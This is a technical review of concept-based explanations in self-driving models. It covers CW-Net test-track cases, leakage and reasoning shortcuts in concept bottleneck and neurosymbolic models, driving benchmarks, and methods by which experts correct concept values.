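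In one example, changing the light from green to red made the planner come to a full stop instead of driving on, and a small set of features changed sharply. This didn't show that those features caused the braking, so Gagvani and colleagues raised them one at a time and measured how much harder the planner braked. If the features did cause the braking, raising those that rose with the red light should increase it, and raising those that fell should reduce it.

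The two measurements agreed in direction in 61% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. The correlation was 0.17, so a feature's response to the picture accounted for about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues describe the agreement as consistently positive but concede that some features that respond to the picture do not clearly affect braking. Knowing which hazard activates a feature therefore does little to help an expert predict how that feature affects the car. Braking may depend on several features acting together, which a test of one feature at a time would miss.

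A feature may reflect the route instruction or the car's own motion rather than the street. Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 pictures through the planner with every combination of three route instructions and two motion histories. The picture accounted for 14% of the variation in the features on its own and another 19% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two thirds came from the route and the car's motion, though these shares would change with different motion histories. So a feature that seems to mean "hazard ahead" because it is active when the car is slowing down may only be tracking the car's speed.

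Edited pictures also have weaknesses. The editing model may change a shadow or a texture along with the traffic light, and the planner may react to that. Gagvani and colleagues also measured only the path the planner chose at one moment, not what would happen if the car followed it.

### Three stops on a test track

On a test track, engineers can change the physical street, so every sensor records a real scene. This is slow, and they can't safely test some changes, such as putting a child in front of the car. Kenny and colleagues used CW-Net on Motional's test car in three situations where the car stopped and the reason was unclear or misleading.

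The best-known case is a car that stopped beside a traffic cone. The safety driver thought the cone had caused the stop. The researchers tested this by removing the cone, but the car still stopped, and CW-Net's output was still "approaching stopped vehicle" even though the lane was empty. Tomov traces this phantom vehicle to the planner's training data.

The car still stopped after the cone was removed, so the cone wasn't necessary for the stop. That alone doesn't rule the cone out as a cause, since a planner that would stop for either a cone or a phantom vehicle would still have stopped for the phantom once the cone was gone. The concept reading supplied the rest of the explanation, which accounts for the stop well but leaves open what on the track triggered the phantom vehicle. It could have been a wall, a painted line or the layout of that stretch. Repeating the manoeuvre elsewhere on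 the track would have narrowed this down.

CW-Net's concept reports were often wrong in the 2024 preprint, so a false "stopped vehicle" report could coincide with a stop by chance. Here the two occurred together both with and without the cone, which makes coincidence less likely. A stronger check would compare these runs with others in which the car passed the same place without braking, to see how often the false report appeared then.

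In the cyclist case, the car stopped reliably and the driver wrongly credited the planner. The activation for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%, and later analysis showed that the driver's added caution was justified. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and emergency braking stopped the car when it got too close. The braking came from rule-based backup systems outside the planner.

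The published accounts differ somewhat on the planner's fault. MIT News writes that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. Tomov writes that the vehicle detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't basing its decisions on that detection. Both can be true if another part of the car's software detected the cyclist.

A reading near zero could mean that the planner had no usable information about the cyclist, or that it had the information but the concept classifier missed it. The second was a serious possibility in the preprint, where the classifier missed almost a quarter of real cases on average. For safety purposes, the planned path resolved the ambiguity, because a planner that properly accounted for the cyclist would not have planned to drive into them. An engineer who finds an unexpectedly low concept should therefore check the path planned before any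 backup system stepped in, since the car's actual movement can't show this.

The third case, a stop near parked cars, provides the weakest evidence. In the version of CW-Net used there, the concept classifier read the planner's internal numbers, but the planner did not use the classifier's output to compute the car's path. Deleting the concepts would have left the path unchanged. A concept that matched the stop would show that the planner's internal numbers contained information about that factor, but not that the planner had used it. Tomov's statement that the explanations directly determine how the car drives therefore does not hold for this version. Neither he nor MIT News includes the parked-car stop among the examples.

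To test whether that reading gives the cause, the team would need to intervene as in the cone case, for example by moving the parked cars and driving past again. Engineers could instead replay the recording through a version of the model in which the concepts do determine the path, and check that it stops at the same place.

### How much the displayed concepts decide

Even when the path has to depend on the concepts, the ones shown on the display may not be the ones that matter. Rountree and colleagues measured this for several models. For the aircraft and CarRacing models, they paired test cases that had mutually exclusive concepts, such as "climb" in one and "dive" in the other. They swapped the concept values between the cases piece by piece and recorded how far the output moved at each step. Since the result can depend on the order of the swaps, they averaged over all orders. They then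 calculated the share of the total movement that came from concepts present in the scene. The bird photographs offered too few comparable cases for this method, so Rountree and colleagues instead set each concept to absent in turn, one photograph at a time, and calculated the present concepts' share of the summed changes in output. The bird figure is therefore not directly comparable with the others.

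| Model and task | Concepts present | Share of the effect from present concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CW-Net, simulated aircraft | 2 of 4 | 50.0% |
| CCW-Net, simulated aircraft | 2 of 4 | 94.5% |
| CW-Net, CarRacing | 1 of 3 | 33.1% |
| CCW-Net, CarRacing | 1 of 3 | 89.8% |
| Concept bottleneck model, bird photographs | Varies | 41.6% |

CW-Net's shares are what one would expect if every concept had the same influence whether or not it was present, even though its concept predictions were at least 90% accurate in both tasks. Predicting the concepts accurately therefore did not make the output depend on the concepts that were present.

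An absent concept can have an effect because its activation is rarely exactly zero. In the invented risk model, the activation of "stopped vehicle ahead" could rise from 0.05 to 0.15. A dashboard that lights up at 0.5 would not show the concept at either value, but the change adds 0.25 to the sum, more than a wet road adds when its activation rises from 0.2 to 0.6. CCW-Net's structure avoids most of this effect because an absent concept adds almost nothing to the output. Its shares were already 88% for the aircraft and about 88% for CarRacing without any of the extra training losses.

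Rountree and colleagues did not run these measurements on the Motional car, and the tasks probably make CW-Net look worse than it would on a road. If exactly one of "left", "right" and "straight" must apply, low values for "left" and "right" indicate a straight road as well as a high value for "straight" does, so an output layer can use either. "Close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", however, can both apply at once.

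The results still weaken the claim that CW-Net's explanations are faithful by design. MIT News quotes Kenny as saying that the network is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions" and that this provides certain guarantees. The guarantee covers the concepts taken together. Tomov makes a stronger claim, writing that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered the braking and the car can report which one. To support that claim for a particular stop, an engineer would have to change that concept and see whether the planner still braked.

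Accuracy figures would not reveal the problem either. When Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10% of the aircraft concept labels during training, CCW-Net's accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%, but the share of the effect that came from present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%. Automatically labeled driving datasets could easily contain that many errors.

### What the online studies measured

The track tests involved few people, so Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study of how far 120 participants agreed with the safety driver's mistaken belief about the car. In the preprint, average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The gap was 1.58 times the typical spread of the answers, which was about 1.3 points (d = 1.58), a very large effect for a study of this kind. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average answer with explanations was lower than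 about 94% of those without.

The participants' beliefs changed, but the planner was the same for everyone. Rating a wrong explanation lower also doesn't show that someone has accepted the right one. People who read "approaching stopped vehicle" on a display would probably become less confident that the cone was responsible even if the display were faulty. The study therefore shows that people take the concepts seriously, which is useful when the concepts are faithful and could be harmful when they are not.

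The version in *Nature* seems to go further. MIT News describes larger online studies, based on real situations on Las Vegas roads, where the explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict how the car would behave. Prediction is a better measure because it can be checked against what the car does next. The article gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the improvement, so the preprint's figures should not be treated as the published result.

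### Reliance, presence and danger

An expert looking at an active concept can easily confuse three questions: what the model relied on, whether the concept was actually present, and what made the scene dangerous. In the driving examples, these questions have different answers.

| | What the output depended on | What was on the road | Where the danger lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop beside the cone | A "stopped vehicle", according to CW-Net | A cone at first, then an empty lane | An unnecessary stop in front of following traffic |
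| Stop for the cyclist | Backup braking, with no sign that the planner used the cyclist | A cyclist | The cyclist, on the planner's chosen path |
| Traffic-light score in GTRS | Partly the car ahead | A car ahead, often near a junction | A red light with no queue in front of it |

A faithful explanation only has to be accurate about the first column. An annotator who compares "approaching stopped vehicle" with the video would be right to mark it as wrong, but deleting it from the record as a labelling error would remove the evidence that an engineer needs.

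The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A car might slow down beside a real cyclist, with the "close to cyclist" concept at 0.95, while the planner is responding to a red light farther on. Because the concept is true and the car does what a careful driver would do, an expert who checks the activation against the video will approve it and may conclude that the planner handles cyclists well. Only a test that changes the concept, the picture or the street could show that the cyclist made no difference, and the expert has no obvious reason to run one.

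Judging how dangerous a condition is requires knowledge that neither the concept's activation nor its contribution contains. In the invented model, "wet road" has a weight of 0.5, which reflects how useful the concept was for predicting risk in the training data, not how much longer this car needs to stop in the rain. A crash analyst might reasonably say that the wet surface was the most dangerous thing about a scene even though it contributed only 0.1 to the prediction. That would be a criticism of the model's weights, because 0.1 is still a correct account of what the model did.

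## When a concept does not mean what its label says

"Close to cyclist" is a label engineers gave to a number in the model. Training pushes that number towards values that reduce the model's errors, which may not reflect how close the car is to a cyclist. When they don't, the display still looks normal, and the car may even drive well until conditions change.

### Information hidden in the decimals

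Suppose the invented risk model is given a street lined with parked cars, where the pedestrian activation is 0.2 and the activations for a stopped vehicle and a wet road are 0. Suppose also that joint training has led the encoder to return 0.62 for "parked cars" when a ball lies between two of them and 0.58 when there is no ball. The sum is then −1.98 with the ball and −2.02 without it. The corresponding risks are 0.121 and 0.117, so only the street with the ball is above the alert line of 0.12.

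An expert would read both activations as "parked cars, about 0.6" and accept them. The extra 0.04 has nothing to do with parked cars. This is leakage, which occurs when a concept activation carries information about the output that is not part of the concept's meaning. The warning about the ball is useful, but it is lost if someone corrects the activation. If an expert sets "parked cars" to 1 in both streets, the risk is 0.17 with or without the ball.

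Activations can carry many such signals. Four yes-or-no concepts have 16 possible combinations, while four activations with two decimals have about 104 million. A predictor that only weights and adds the activations can't respond much to a difference of 0.04, but a neural network in its place could learn to treat 0.58 and 0.62 as opposite signals.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept activations can encode information beyond the labelled concepts. The same year, Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to argue that the concepts in bottleneck models did not correspond to meaningful parts of the picture. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, disputed that this is true in general, because heat maps for their own model could match the concepts' meanings. But a sensible heat map doesn't rule out leakage. In the invented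 street, the map for "parked cars" could cover both the cars and the ball between them.

A rough test for leakage is to round every activation to 0 or 1, retrain the predictor on the rounded values and measure how much accuracy drops. The drop will probably overstate the leakage, since rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, such as that about a half-hidden pedestrian.

Rounding can also be a permanent fix. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) passes only 0s and 1s to the predictor to avoid leakage. In the invented street, "parked cars" then becomes 1 and "pedestrian" becomes 0, and the risk is 0.119 in both cases. Rounding removes the leak, but it also removes the warning about the ball.

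Hard values also make individual mistakes more serious. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that when one wrong concept is enough to change the answer, the risk of a wrong answer grows with the number of concepts. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, each independently wrong 3% of the time, 47% of scenes would contain at least one error.

### Pedestrians reported as red lights

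Rounding doesn't help when a model confuses whole concepts. If a car must stop for both red lights and pedestrians, a model that labels every pedestrian as a red light will still stop the car every time. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses such reasoning shortcuts, in which a model produces correct outputs using concepts that don't have their intended meaning. In the paper's example, engineers reuse the concepts in an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, and the ambulance then drives on towards pedestrians it has labelled as red lights.

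In the neurosymbolic models considered here, a network predicts yes-or-no concepts, and logical rules written by people turn these into an action. The models are usually trained with labels only for the actions. The table, which leaves out green lights, shows two shortcuts from a simplified driving example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025).

| On the road | Intended concepts | One shortcut | Another shortcut | Must the car stop? |
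|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | None | None | No |
| Red light | Red light | Red light | Pedestrian | Yes |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Red light | Pedestrian | Yes |
| Both | Both | Red light | Pedestrian | Yes |

Marconato and colleagues derived a formula for the number of concept assignments that give the correct output on all the training data. Here, the empty road must map to "none", but each of the other three scenes can map to any of the three combinations that trigger a stop, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments. Only one of them is intended. More footage with the same labels can't eliminate the other 26, because they all predict every stop correctly.

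*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. The stop rule treats red lights and pedestrians alike, so a model can swap the two concepts and still satisfy the rule. Training the model on a second task that treats them differently can remove the ambiguity. When Marconato and colleagues trained models to add pairs of handwritten digits, using only a few combinations, the F1 score for recognising the digits was 0%. Models that had to predict both the sum and the product scored at least 98%. A driving model could perhaps also learn to predict where the car stops, since drivers stop at the line for a red light and short of the person for a pedestrian.

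Another remedy is to design the encoder so that each concept depends only on its own object. In the example, this leaves only the intended assignment if the training data include red lights without pedestrians and pedestrians without red lights. If pedestrians cross only at red lights in the data, a model that never detects a pedestrian fits equally well. Marconato and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained such models on 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. The F1 score was at least 85% for the sums and below 1% for the digits.

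### Actions and concepts in BDD-OIA

BDD-OIA is a set of dashcam scenes with labels for 21 concepts and four actions: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Marconato and colleagues used it to test DeepProbLog, a neurosymbolic model whose outputs always obey the rules it is given. After training on action labels alone, its F1 score was 71.4% for actions and 39.4% for concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts for scenes that had many different ones.

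Adding concept labels to the training raised the concept score to 60.5% and lowered the action score to 68.2%. The concept score may be close to the limit for these data, since a network trained only to predict the concepts scored 60.3% and Sawada and Nakamura's model scored 62.1%.

The mismatch comes partly from the labels themselves. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compare two BDD-OIA frames in which people are crossing the road. Annotators marked "pedestrian" in the frame where the people were the only reason to stop, but not in the frame that also had a red light. In these frames the label means "pedestrian who made the car stop", so a model that learned it perfectly would report no pedestrian when people cross at a red light. The ambulance in the earlier example would again be dangerous, even though the model had learned no shortcut. The faulty labels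 also lower the concept score of a model that correctly detects those people.

Some BDD-OIA concepts have very few examples, and others are impossible to label correctly from a single frame. Concept datasets outside driving have similar problems. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten most common concept datasets in 123 papers, and found noisy labels in six and subjective concepts in eight. More labels help only if annotators use the definition the expert has in mind.

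*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces SDD-OIA, a synthetic counterpart that avoids annotation errors. Software picks an action, chooses concepts that lead to it and renders a 3D traffic scene containing them. The researchers also tested the models under changed rules for emergencies, like those for the ambulance. The table gives the F1 scores.

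| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions under changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80% | 49% | 62% |
| Logic Tensor Networks (neurosymbolic) | 82% | 46% | 72% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60% | 61% | 45% |
| Ordinary network | 93% | 44% | 47% |
| Model based on CLIP | 90% | 43% | 81% |

The ordinary network had the best action score under the original rules, but that score fell by about half under the new ones. Testing only its actions under the original rules would not have predicted this drop.

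Bortolotti and colleagues also measured concept collapse, which is 1 minus the share of concept combinations that a model uses. In the red-light example, a model that outputs only "none" and "red light" uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. DeepProbLog had a collapse of 0.86 on SDD-OIA. A team needs a labelled test set to calculate collapse, but it doesn't need to know which concepts the model has confused.

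Models with better concepts did not always perform better under the new rules. The concept bottleneck model, trained with about 700 examples labelled for nine important concepts, had the best concept score but the worst action score under the new rules. Its action score was already low under the original rules, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to a final layer too simple for those rules. The model based on CLIP, a network pre-trained on pictures and captions, had the worst concept score, but its action score fell the least. However, the concepts for CLIP and the ordinary network came from readouts fitted after training, which add their own errors, so these two models' concept scores are not directly comparable with the others.

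Leaving out concepts doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), vision-language models fine-tuned to predict actions directly from SDD-OIA images struggled to learn the driving rules. Fine-tuning did help them recognise concepts in unfamiliar scenes, so such models may be more useful for supplying concepts to human-written rules.

### Lower confidence in confused concepts

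A model can be highly confident about a concept that it has confused with another. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) found this in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*. In their BDD-OIA tests, DeepProbLog had a concept F1 score of only 34%, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 84%. Confidence in the final output is also a poor warning sign. On a digit-addition task, the calibration error for the sums was only about 2%, although the model got just 43% of the digits right.

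The BEARS method trains several concept networks one after another. Each must predict the actions correctly but use different concepts from the earlier networks. One network might classify every stop scene as a red light, and another might classify it as a pedestrian. Averaging their outputs gives 0.5 for both concepts, while "green light", which both networks predict alike, stays close to 0 or 1. On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the calibration error from 84% to 58% for all concepts taken together, and from 75% to 14% for those that determine whether to go forward or stop.

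The averaged model still can't distinguish pedestrians from red lights, but annotators can use its uncertainty to choose the labels that would help most. In a test with coloured shapes, 50 labels chosen this way raised concept accuracy to more than 90%, compared with about 75% for randomly chosen labels. Training takes longer with each added network, though 5 to 10 were enough in these experiments.

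A value of 0.5 can still mislead an expert who expects it to describe the road. The pedestrian may be hard to see, or the training data may have left the meaning of "pedestrian" ambiguous. A clearer image would help only in the first case.

### Hazards outside the list

If a hazard such as a mattress activates no concept, logical rules can turn the omission into a false statement. The BDD-OIA rules define the road as clear if and only if there is no obstacle, and a clear road permits the car to move forward. A model that does not classify the mattress as an obstacle therefore outputs "road clear". This error is dangerous, but an expert looking at the picture can dispute it.

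The BDD-OIA list also includes "other obstacle", a concept that could cover the mattress. But readers can't tell from one number for mattresses, fallen branches and stray dogs which of them the model can recognise. Skirzyński and colleagues created synthetic pictures of fictional robots whose feet come in ten varieties, and researchers can study this problem by withholding one variety from training. A driving team could similarly withhold all scenes with wheelchair users and then check whether "pedestrian" activates for them.

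Unlabelled concepts like those of Sawada and Nakamura can cover some of what a list of labelled concepts leaves out. On the bird photographs, adding them reduced the error of a jointly trained bottleneck from 19.9% to 17.7%, about the same as an ordinary network's. For BDD-OIA, Sawada and Nakamura added nine unlabelled concepts to the 21 labelled ones. The unlabelled concepts may also reduce leakage by carrying information that the labelled concepts would otherwise encode.

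Leakage can hide an incomplete concept list. If the list omits a hazard, a bottleneck model should be less accurate than an ordinary network, but it can match the network when its other concepts carry information about that hazard. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete, unless the model stays equally accurate when its concept activations are rounded.

### Features named from their strongest examples

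In the autoencoder that Motzkus and Bernhard selected, an average feature could be active for up to a quarter of all candidate paths. People might name the feature from the ten scenes that activate it most strongly, but these are a tiny and extreme sample of the cases where it is active. Even if all ten show a car close ahead, the feature might respond to low speed or the layout of a junction in ordinary traffic.

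Heat maps can also lead people to misname a feature. Motzkus and Bernhard mention features that highlight everything except a particular object, but only when that object is present. Someone looking at the map could easily name such a feature after the background.

To test whether the name "car ahead" fits a feature, engineers could draw a random sample from all scenes in which the feature is active, even weakly, and add some in which it is inactive. Someone who doesn't know the feature's name would then mark whether each scene has a car ahead. If 60 of 100 active scenes do, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%, which is too low to treat "car ahead" as a description of the road. Testing a group of features this way would take an afternoon, far less work than labelling a training set.

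### Prototypes that show what a concept matched

Colamonaco and colleagues address a related problem, which is that an expert can see a labelled concept's activation but not the visual evidence behind it. Their model divides a picture into parts and compares each part with stored example pictures, called prototypes. Each part takes on the concepts of the prototypes it most resembles, and the predictor computes the output from those concepts. For example, if two prototypes have the concept "red", then "red" means that a part looks like one of those two pictures.

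Halfway through training, the method replaces every prototype with the closest real image part. It also recalculates the prototype's internal numbers from that image part, so they can't contain information that the image part lacks. People can then check a table of prototypes and concepts and correct any wrong rows.

Such a table might have helped engineers find what triggered the phantom vehicle on the Motional test track. A prototype showing a bare wall with the label "stopped vehicle" would have pointed to the cause, and an engineer could have relabelled or deleted that prototype. Colamonaco and colleagues tested both corrections on images of coloured digits, after training with deliberately noisy labels. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

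The method was about as accurate as a standard bottleneck on bird photographs (90.0% of concepts correct versus 89.9%) but less accurate on celebrity faces (78.5% versus 81.3%). More prototypes improve accuracy but give people more to check. The results also depend partly on how well the software divides up the picture.

None of these tests involved driving, where many concepts can't be shown in a cropped picture. A stopped car looks the same as a moving one in a still image, and "close to cyclist" depends on a distance that the crop removes. A prototype can also be ambiguous. If the table shows a white van with its hazard lights on next to "stopped vehicle", the match could depend on the lights, the shape or the colour, and an expert would need more examples to tell which.

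## Correcting concept values in single cases

To override a concept value, an expert looks at the recording and decides whether the concept was present. In the invented street scene, the lane ahead is empty, so the expert changes the activation for "stopped vehicle ahead" from 0.9 to 0 and leaves the others alone. This removes the vehicle's contribution of 2.25, so the sum falls from 0.15 to −2.1 and the risk from about 0.54 to 0.11, which clears the alert. Changing "parked cars" from 0.6 to 0 instead would lower the risk only to about 0.39.

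The replacement value needs care. Koh and colleagues found that the training method affects how well overrides work. A predictor trained separately on true concept labels was trained on zeros and ones, so an expert's 0 matches its training data. A jointly trained predictor may have learned that an empty lane usually comes with an activation of 0.15, and an exact 0 could produce odd outputs. Some activations, such as scores for how well a picture matches a phrase, have no natural 0 or 1. For these, Skirzyński and colleagues insert the 5th percentile of the training scores for "absent" and the 95th for "present". In a planner like CW-Net, which computes concepts for each candidate path, the expert would have to correct the concept for every path, or the planner would compare corrected paths with uncorrected ones.

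### Which concept to check first

An expert with little time should start with a concept that is both uncertain and influential. If the model is almost sure about a concept, a check will probably confirm it, and if the concept has little influence, correcting it changes little. Skirzyński and colleagues combine the two considerations in one score, shown here for the risk model:

score = p × (1 − p) × |risk with the concept at 1 − risk with the concept at 0|

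Here p is the activation, read as the probability that the concept is present. The product p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the model is nearly certain. If some concepts take longer to check than others, the score is divided by the time each check takes.

| Concept | Activation | Risk if set to 0 | Risk if set to 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near lane | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.035 |
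| Stopped vehicle ahead | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.044 |
| Wet road | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.019 |
| Parked cars along the street | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

The expert would check the parked cars first because the model's prediction for them is uncertain, although neither answer would clear the alert. For yes-or-no decisions, Skirzyński and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a check will change the decision. Only correcting the stopped vehicle can clear this alert, and its activation of 0.9 implies a 10% chance that the expert will set it to 0. Their rule skips every case in which this chance is 20% or less, so nobody would check the scene. An activation of 0.7 would raise the chance to 30%, and the expert would check the stopped vehicle first under either measure.

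Both measures rely on the model's confidence being accurate, which is a problem with phantom vehicles. Marconato and colleagues found that models can be very confident about concepts they have confused. A reviewer investigating false alerts should therefore start with any concept whose correction alone could clear the alert, however confident the model is about it.

### What corrections achieved in tests

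Researchers have measured the effect of overrides mostly on pictures of birds and other objects, not on driving scenes. Koh and colleagues left open whether choosing the most informative concepts would make corrections more effective. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that it can. With the same number of corrections, correcting concepts in an informed order reduced the error more than tenfold compared with the usual baseline, although the advantage varied considerably with the granularity of the corrections.

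*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) applied one of Shin and colleagues' orderings to the bird photographs, whose concepts fall into 28 groups such as beak colour. Correcting 10 groups gave about 60% of the possible improvement, and correcting more than 19 added very little.

Such results probably overstate how well the method works. Most of these experiments use recorded correct labels in place of a real expert, though Bogani and colleagues studied corrections by real people. In the bird experiments, the usual labels are also identical for every picture of a species, so correcting enough of them nearly gives away the species. Steinmann and colleagues' model was almost always right after full correction of the concept values in pictures it had flagged as likely mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues used the noisier labels for individual photographs,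 and their model reached only 70.6% accuracy on 25 species after correction.

Their own benchmark, published in 2026, also tests less reliable correctors. The model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types using seven body parts. The table shows its accuracy after corrections from the recorded labels, from a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time, and from a language model given the picture.

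| Source of corrections | No corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

One perfect correction removed almost half of the errors, and further corrections hardly helped. With the simulated expert, accuracy fell as the number of checks grew, because each check could replace a correct value with a wrong one.

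The language model was also right about 80% of the time, yet its corrections did more harm than good. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, where it did no better than chance, and this was the concept that most often needed correction. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped its answers on this concept with the simulated expert's, the language model's corrections helped and the expert's did more harm than good. An annotator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the value of their corrections. If a driving model mostly confuses stopped and parked cars, the annotator has to be good at telling those apart.

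Expert mistakes do more harm when a model is more responsive to expert corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models which gain more from correct overrides also tend to lose more from incorrect ones.

Rare outcomes, such as collisions, can reveal that a model hardly responds to correction. In a version of the robot task where 87.5% of robots belonged to one type, a single perfect correction raised the plain bottleneck's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%. Another design, which represents each concept as a probability distribution, classified every robot as the common type, and its accuracy stayed at 87.5% after one correction. It had learned nearly identical internal values for "present" and "absent" because its detector could not recognise two of the three concepts that mattered. A similar risk model could achieve high accuracy by labelling every scene safe, and still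 label a scene safe after an expert pointed out a pedestrian.

Overriding concept values cannot supply a concept that is missing from the list. Skirzyński and colleagues withheld four of the ten types of robot foot from training and gave the model separate concepts for the other six. After they corrected every concept, the model correctly classified 92% of robots with familiar feet, but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet.

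The source of the training labels made an even larger difference. The next table compares models trained on human or recorded concept labels with models trained on labels from CLIP. In each case, Skirzyński and colleagues set every concept to its true value in the pictures their rule selected.

| Task | Source of concept labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 12 concepts | Recorded labels | 77.6% | 85.7% |
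| Robots, same 12 concepts | CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Skin lesions | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions | CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| 25 bird species | Annotators | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| 25 bird species | CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |

When CLIP supplied the concept labels, changing concept values to the correct ones made the predictions worse. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to leakage, where the activations carry extra information that the model uses for its predictions and that an override erases. Accuracy on the robots fell by a similar amount when they replaced the activations with the model's own yes-or-no answers, without correcting them. A driving team that labels its concepts with vision models could run the same test, which needs no expert, before letting anyone correct concept values.

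### Spreading one correction to related concepts

Concept errors often occur together. If an encoder misidentifies a row of cones as vehicles, the activations for "stopped vehicle ahead" and "parked cars" may both be too high, and an ordinary override fixes only one of them. Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced in 2024, also estimate how strongly the concepts vary together, so correcting one concept can adjust the others.

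Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the procedure in four steps. The expert or a selection rule chooses a concept, and the expert's answer sets its logit, the number that the sigmoid turns into an activation. The model then shifts the logits of the remaining concepts. Finally, it draws many sets of yes-or-no values from the new probabilities and averages the resulting predictions. For a single corrected concept, the shift is:

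new logit = old logit + (covariance / variance) × change in the corrected logit

The covariance measures how the two concepts vary together, and the variance is that of the corrected concept. Suppose the expert marks the stopped vehicle as absent, which the model enters as 0.01 because an exact 0 has no finite logit. Its logit falls from 2.20 to −4.60, a change of about −6.8. If the ratio of covariance to variance is 0.2, the logit for parked cars falls from 0.41 to −0.95, and the activation from 0.6 to 0.28.

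This helps if cones caused both readings. But if the street really is lined with parked cars, the expert's correct answer about one concept makes the value of another wrong. An expert who uses such a model should check every concept whose value changed.

Hoffmann and colleagues' version adds the covariance estimate to an already trained bottleneck model and keeps the rest of the model frozen. On the bird photographs, training this addition took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours for a stochastic model trained from scratch. Accuracy, averaged from no corrections to all of them, rose from 95.5% to 96.8%. Including corrections in training raised it to 97.0% but took almost four hours.

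The gain could be smaller in driving, because concepts in road scenes are less strongly correlated than in the bird data, where all images of a species share the same labels. After only a few corrections, the quickly trained version also did worse than the stochastic model trained from scratch, and a reviewer of driving scenes would rarely make more than a few. It would still be practical for a company that has already validated its model, because switching off the addition restores the original predictions exactly.

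### Storing corrections for similar scenes

An ordinary override applies to only one case, so an expert would have to remove the same phantom vehicle every time the car passed the same spot. Steinmann and colleagues store each correction with the scene's encoding, the list of numbers that enters the last layer of the concept encoder. For a new scene, their system finds the nearest stored encoding and, if it lies within a set distance, applies the correction stored with it. Otherwise, the model predicts as usual.

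In one test, the memory held simulated corrections for bird photographs, and the model then classified blurred, noisy or recoloured copies of the same photographs. Accuracy rose from 64.8% to 69.1% overall, and from 5.0% to 88.7% on the copies where the memory applied a correction. Because the model was tested on altered copies rather than new photographs, the equivalent driving task is closer to recognising a known street in the rain than to handling a new street.

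The memory also helped a model classify handwritten digits as odd or even after 95% of the nines were removed from its training data, raising accuracy from 91.2% to 94.0%. Retraining on the same corrections did better than the memory on the birds (74.7%) and worse on these digits (91.8%). Another advantage of the memory is that an engineer can read its entries and delete a bad one.

The stored mistakes can also help decide which scenes an expert should check, because a scene close to several known mistakes is suspicious even if the model is confident. On the ordinary bird photographs, this method was about as good as using the model's confidence. It was much better on coloured digits, where the model had learned a misleading link with colour during training. There it ranked a wrong prediction as more suspicious than a correct one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for confidence. The method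 is therefore a promising way to find phantom vehicles that the model predicts with high confidence, provided that experts have already corrected a few.

In *RESPOND*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a memory for driving decisions. Their system divides the car's surroundings into a grid of 15 cells, three lanes by five segments from back to front, and assigns each cell a risk level from 0 (safe) to 3 (critical). These levels come from formulas for distance and relative motion, not from a learned concept encoder, but a driver can read and discuss them much as they would learned concepts. A language model chooses an action once a second, with help from fixed rules and stored patterns.

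When RESPOND proposes an action, the driver can suggest another, such as "accelerate" instead of "keep lane". The system turns this into a rule, for example "if the risk ahead is below 0.6, accelerate", and stores it in the driver's profile. It applies such rules only while the risk ahead and behind is below 0.75. The driver's feedback therefore changes the system's response to a risk pattern but not the risk values.

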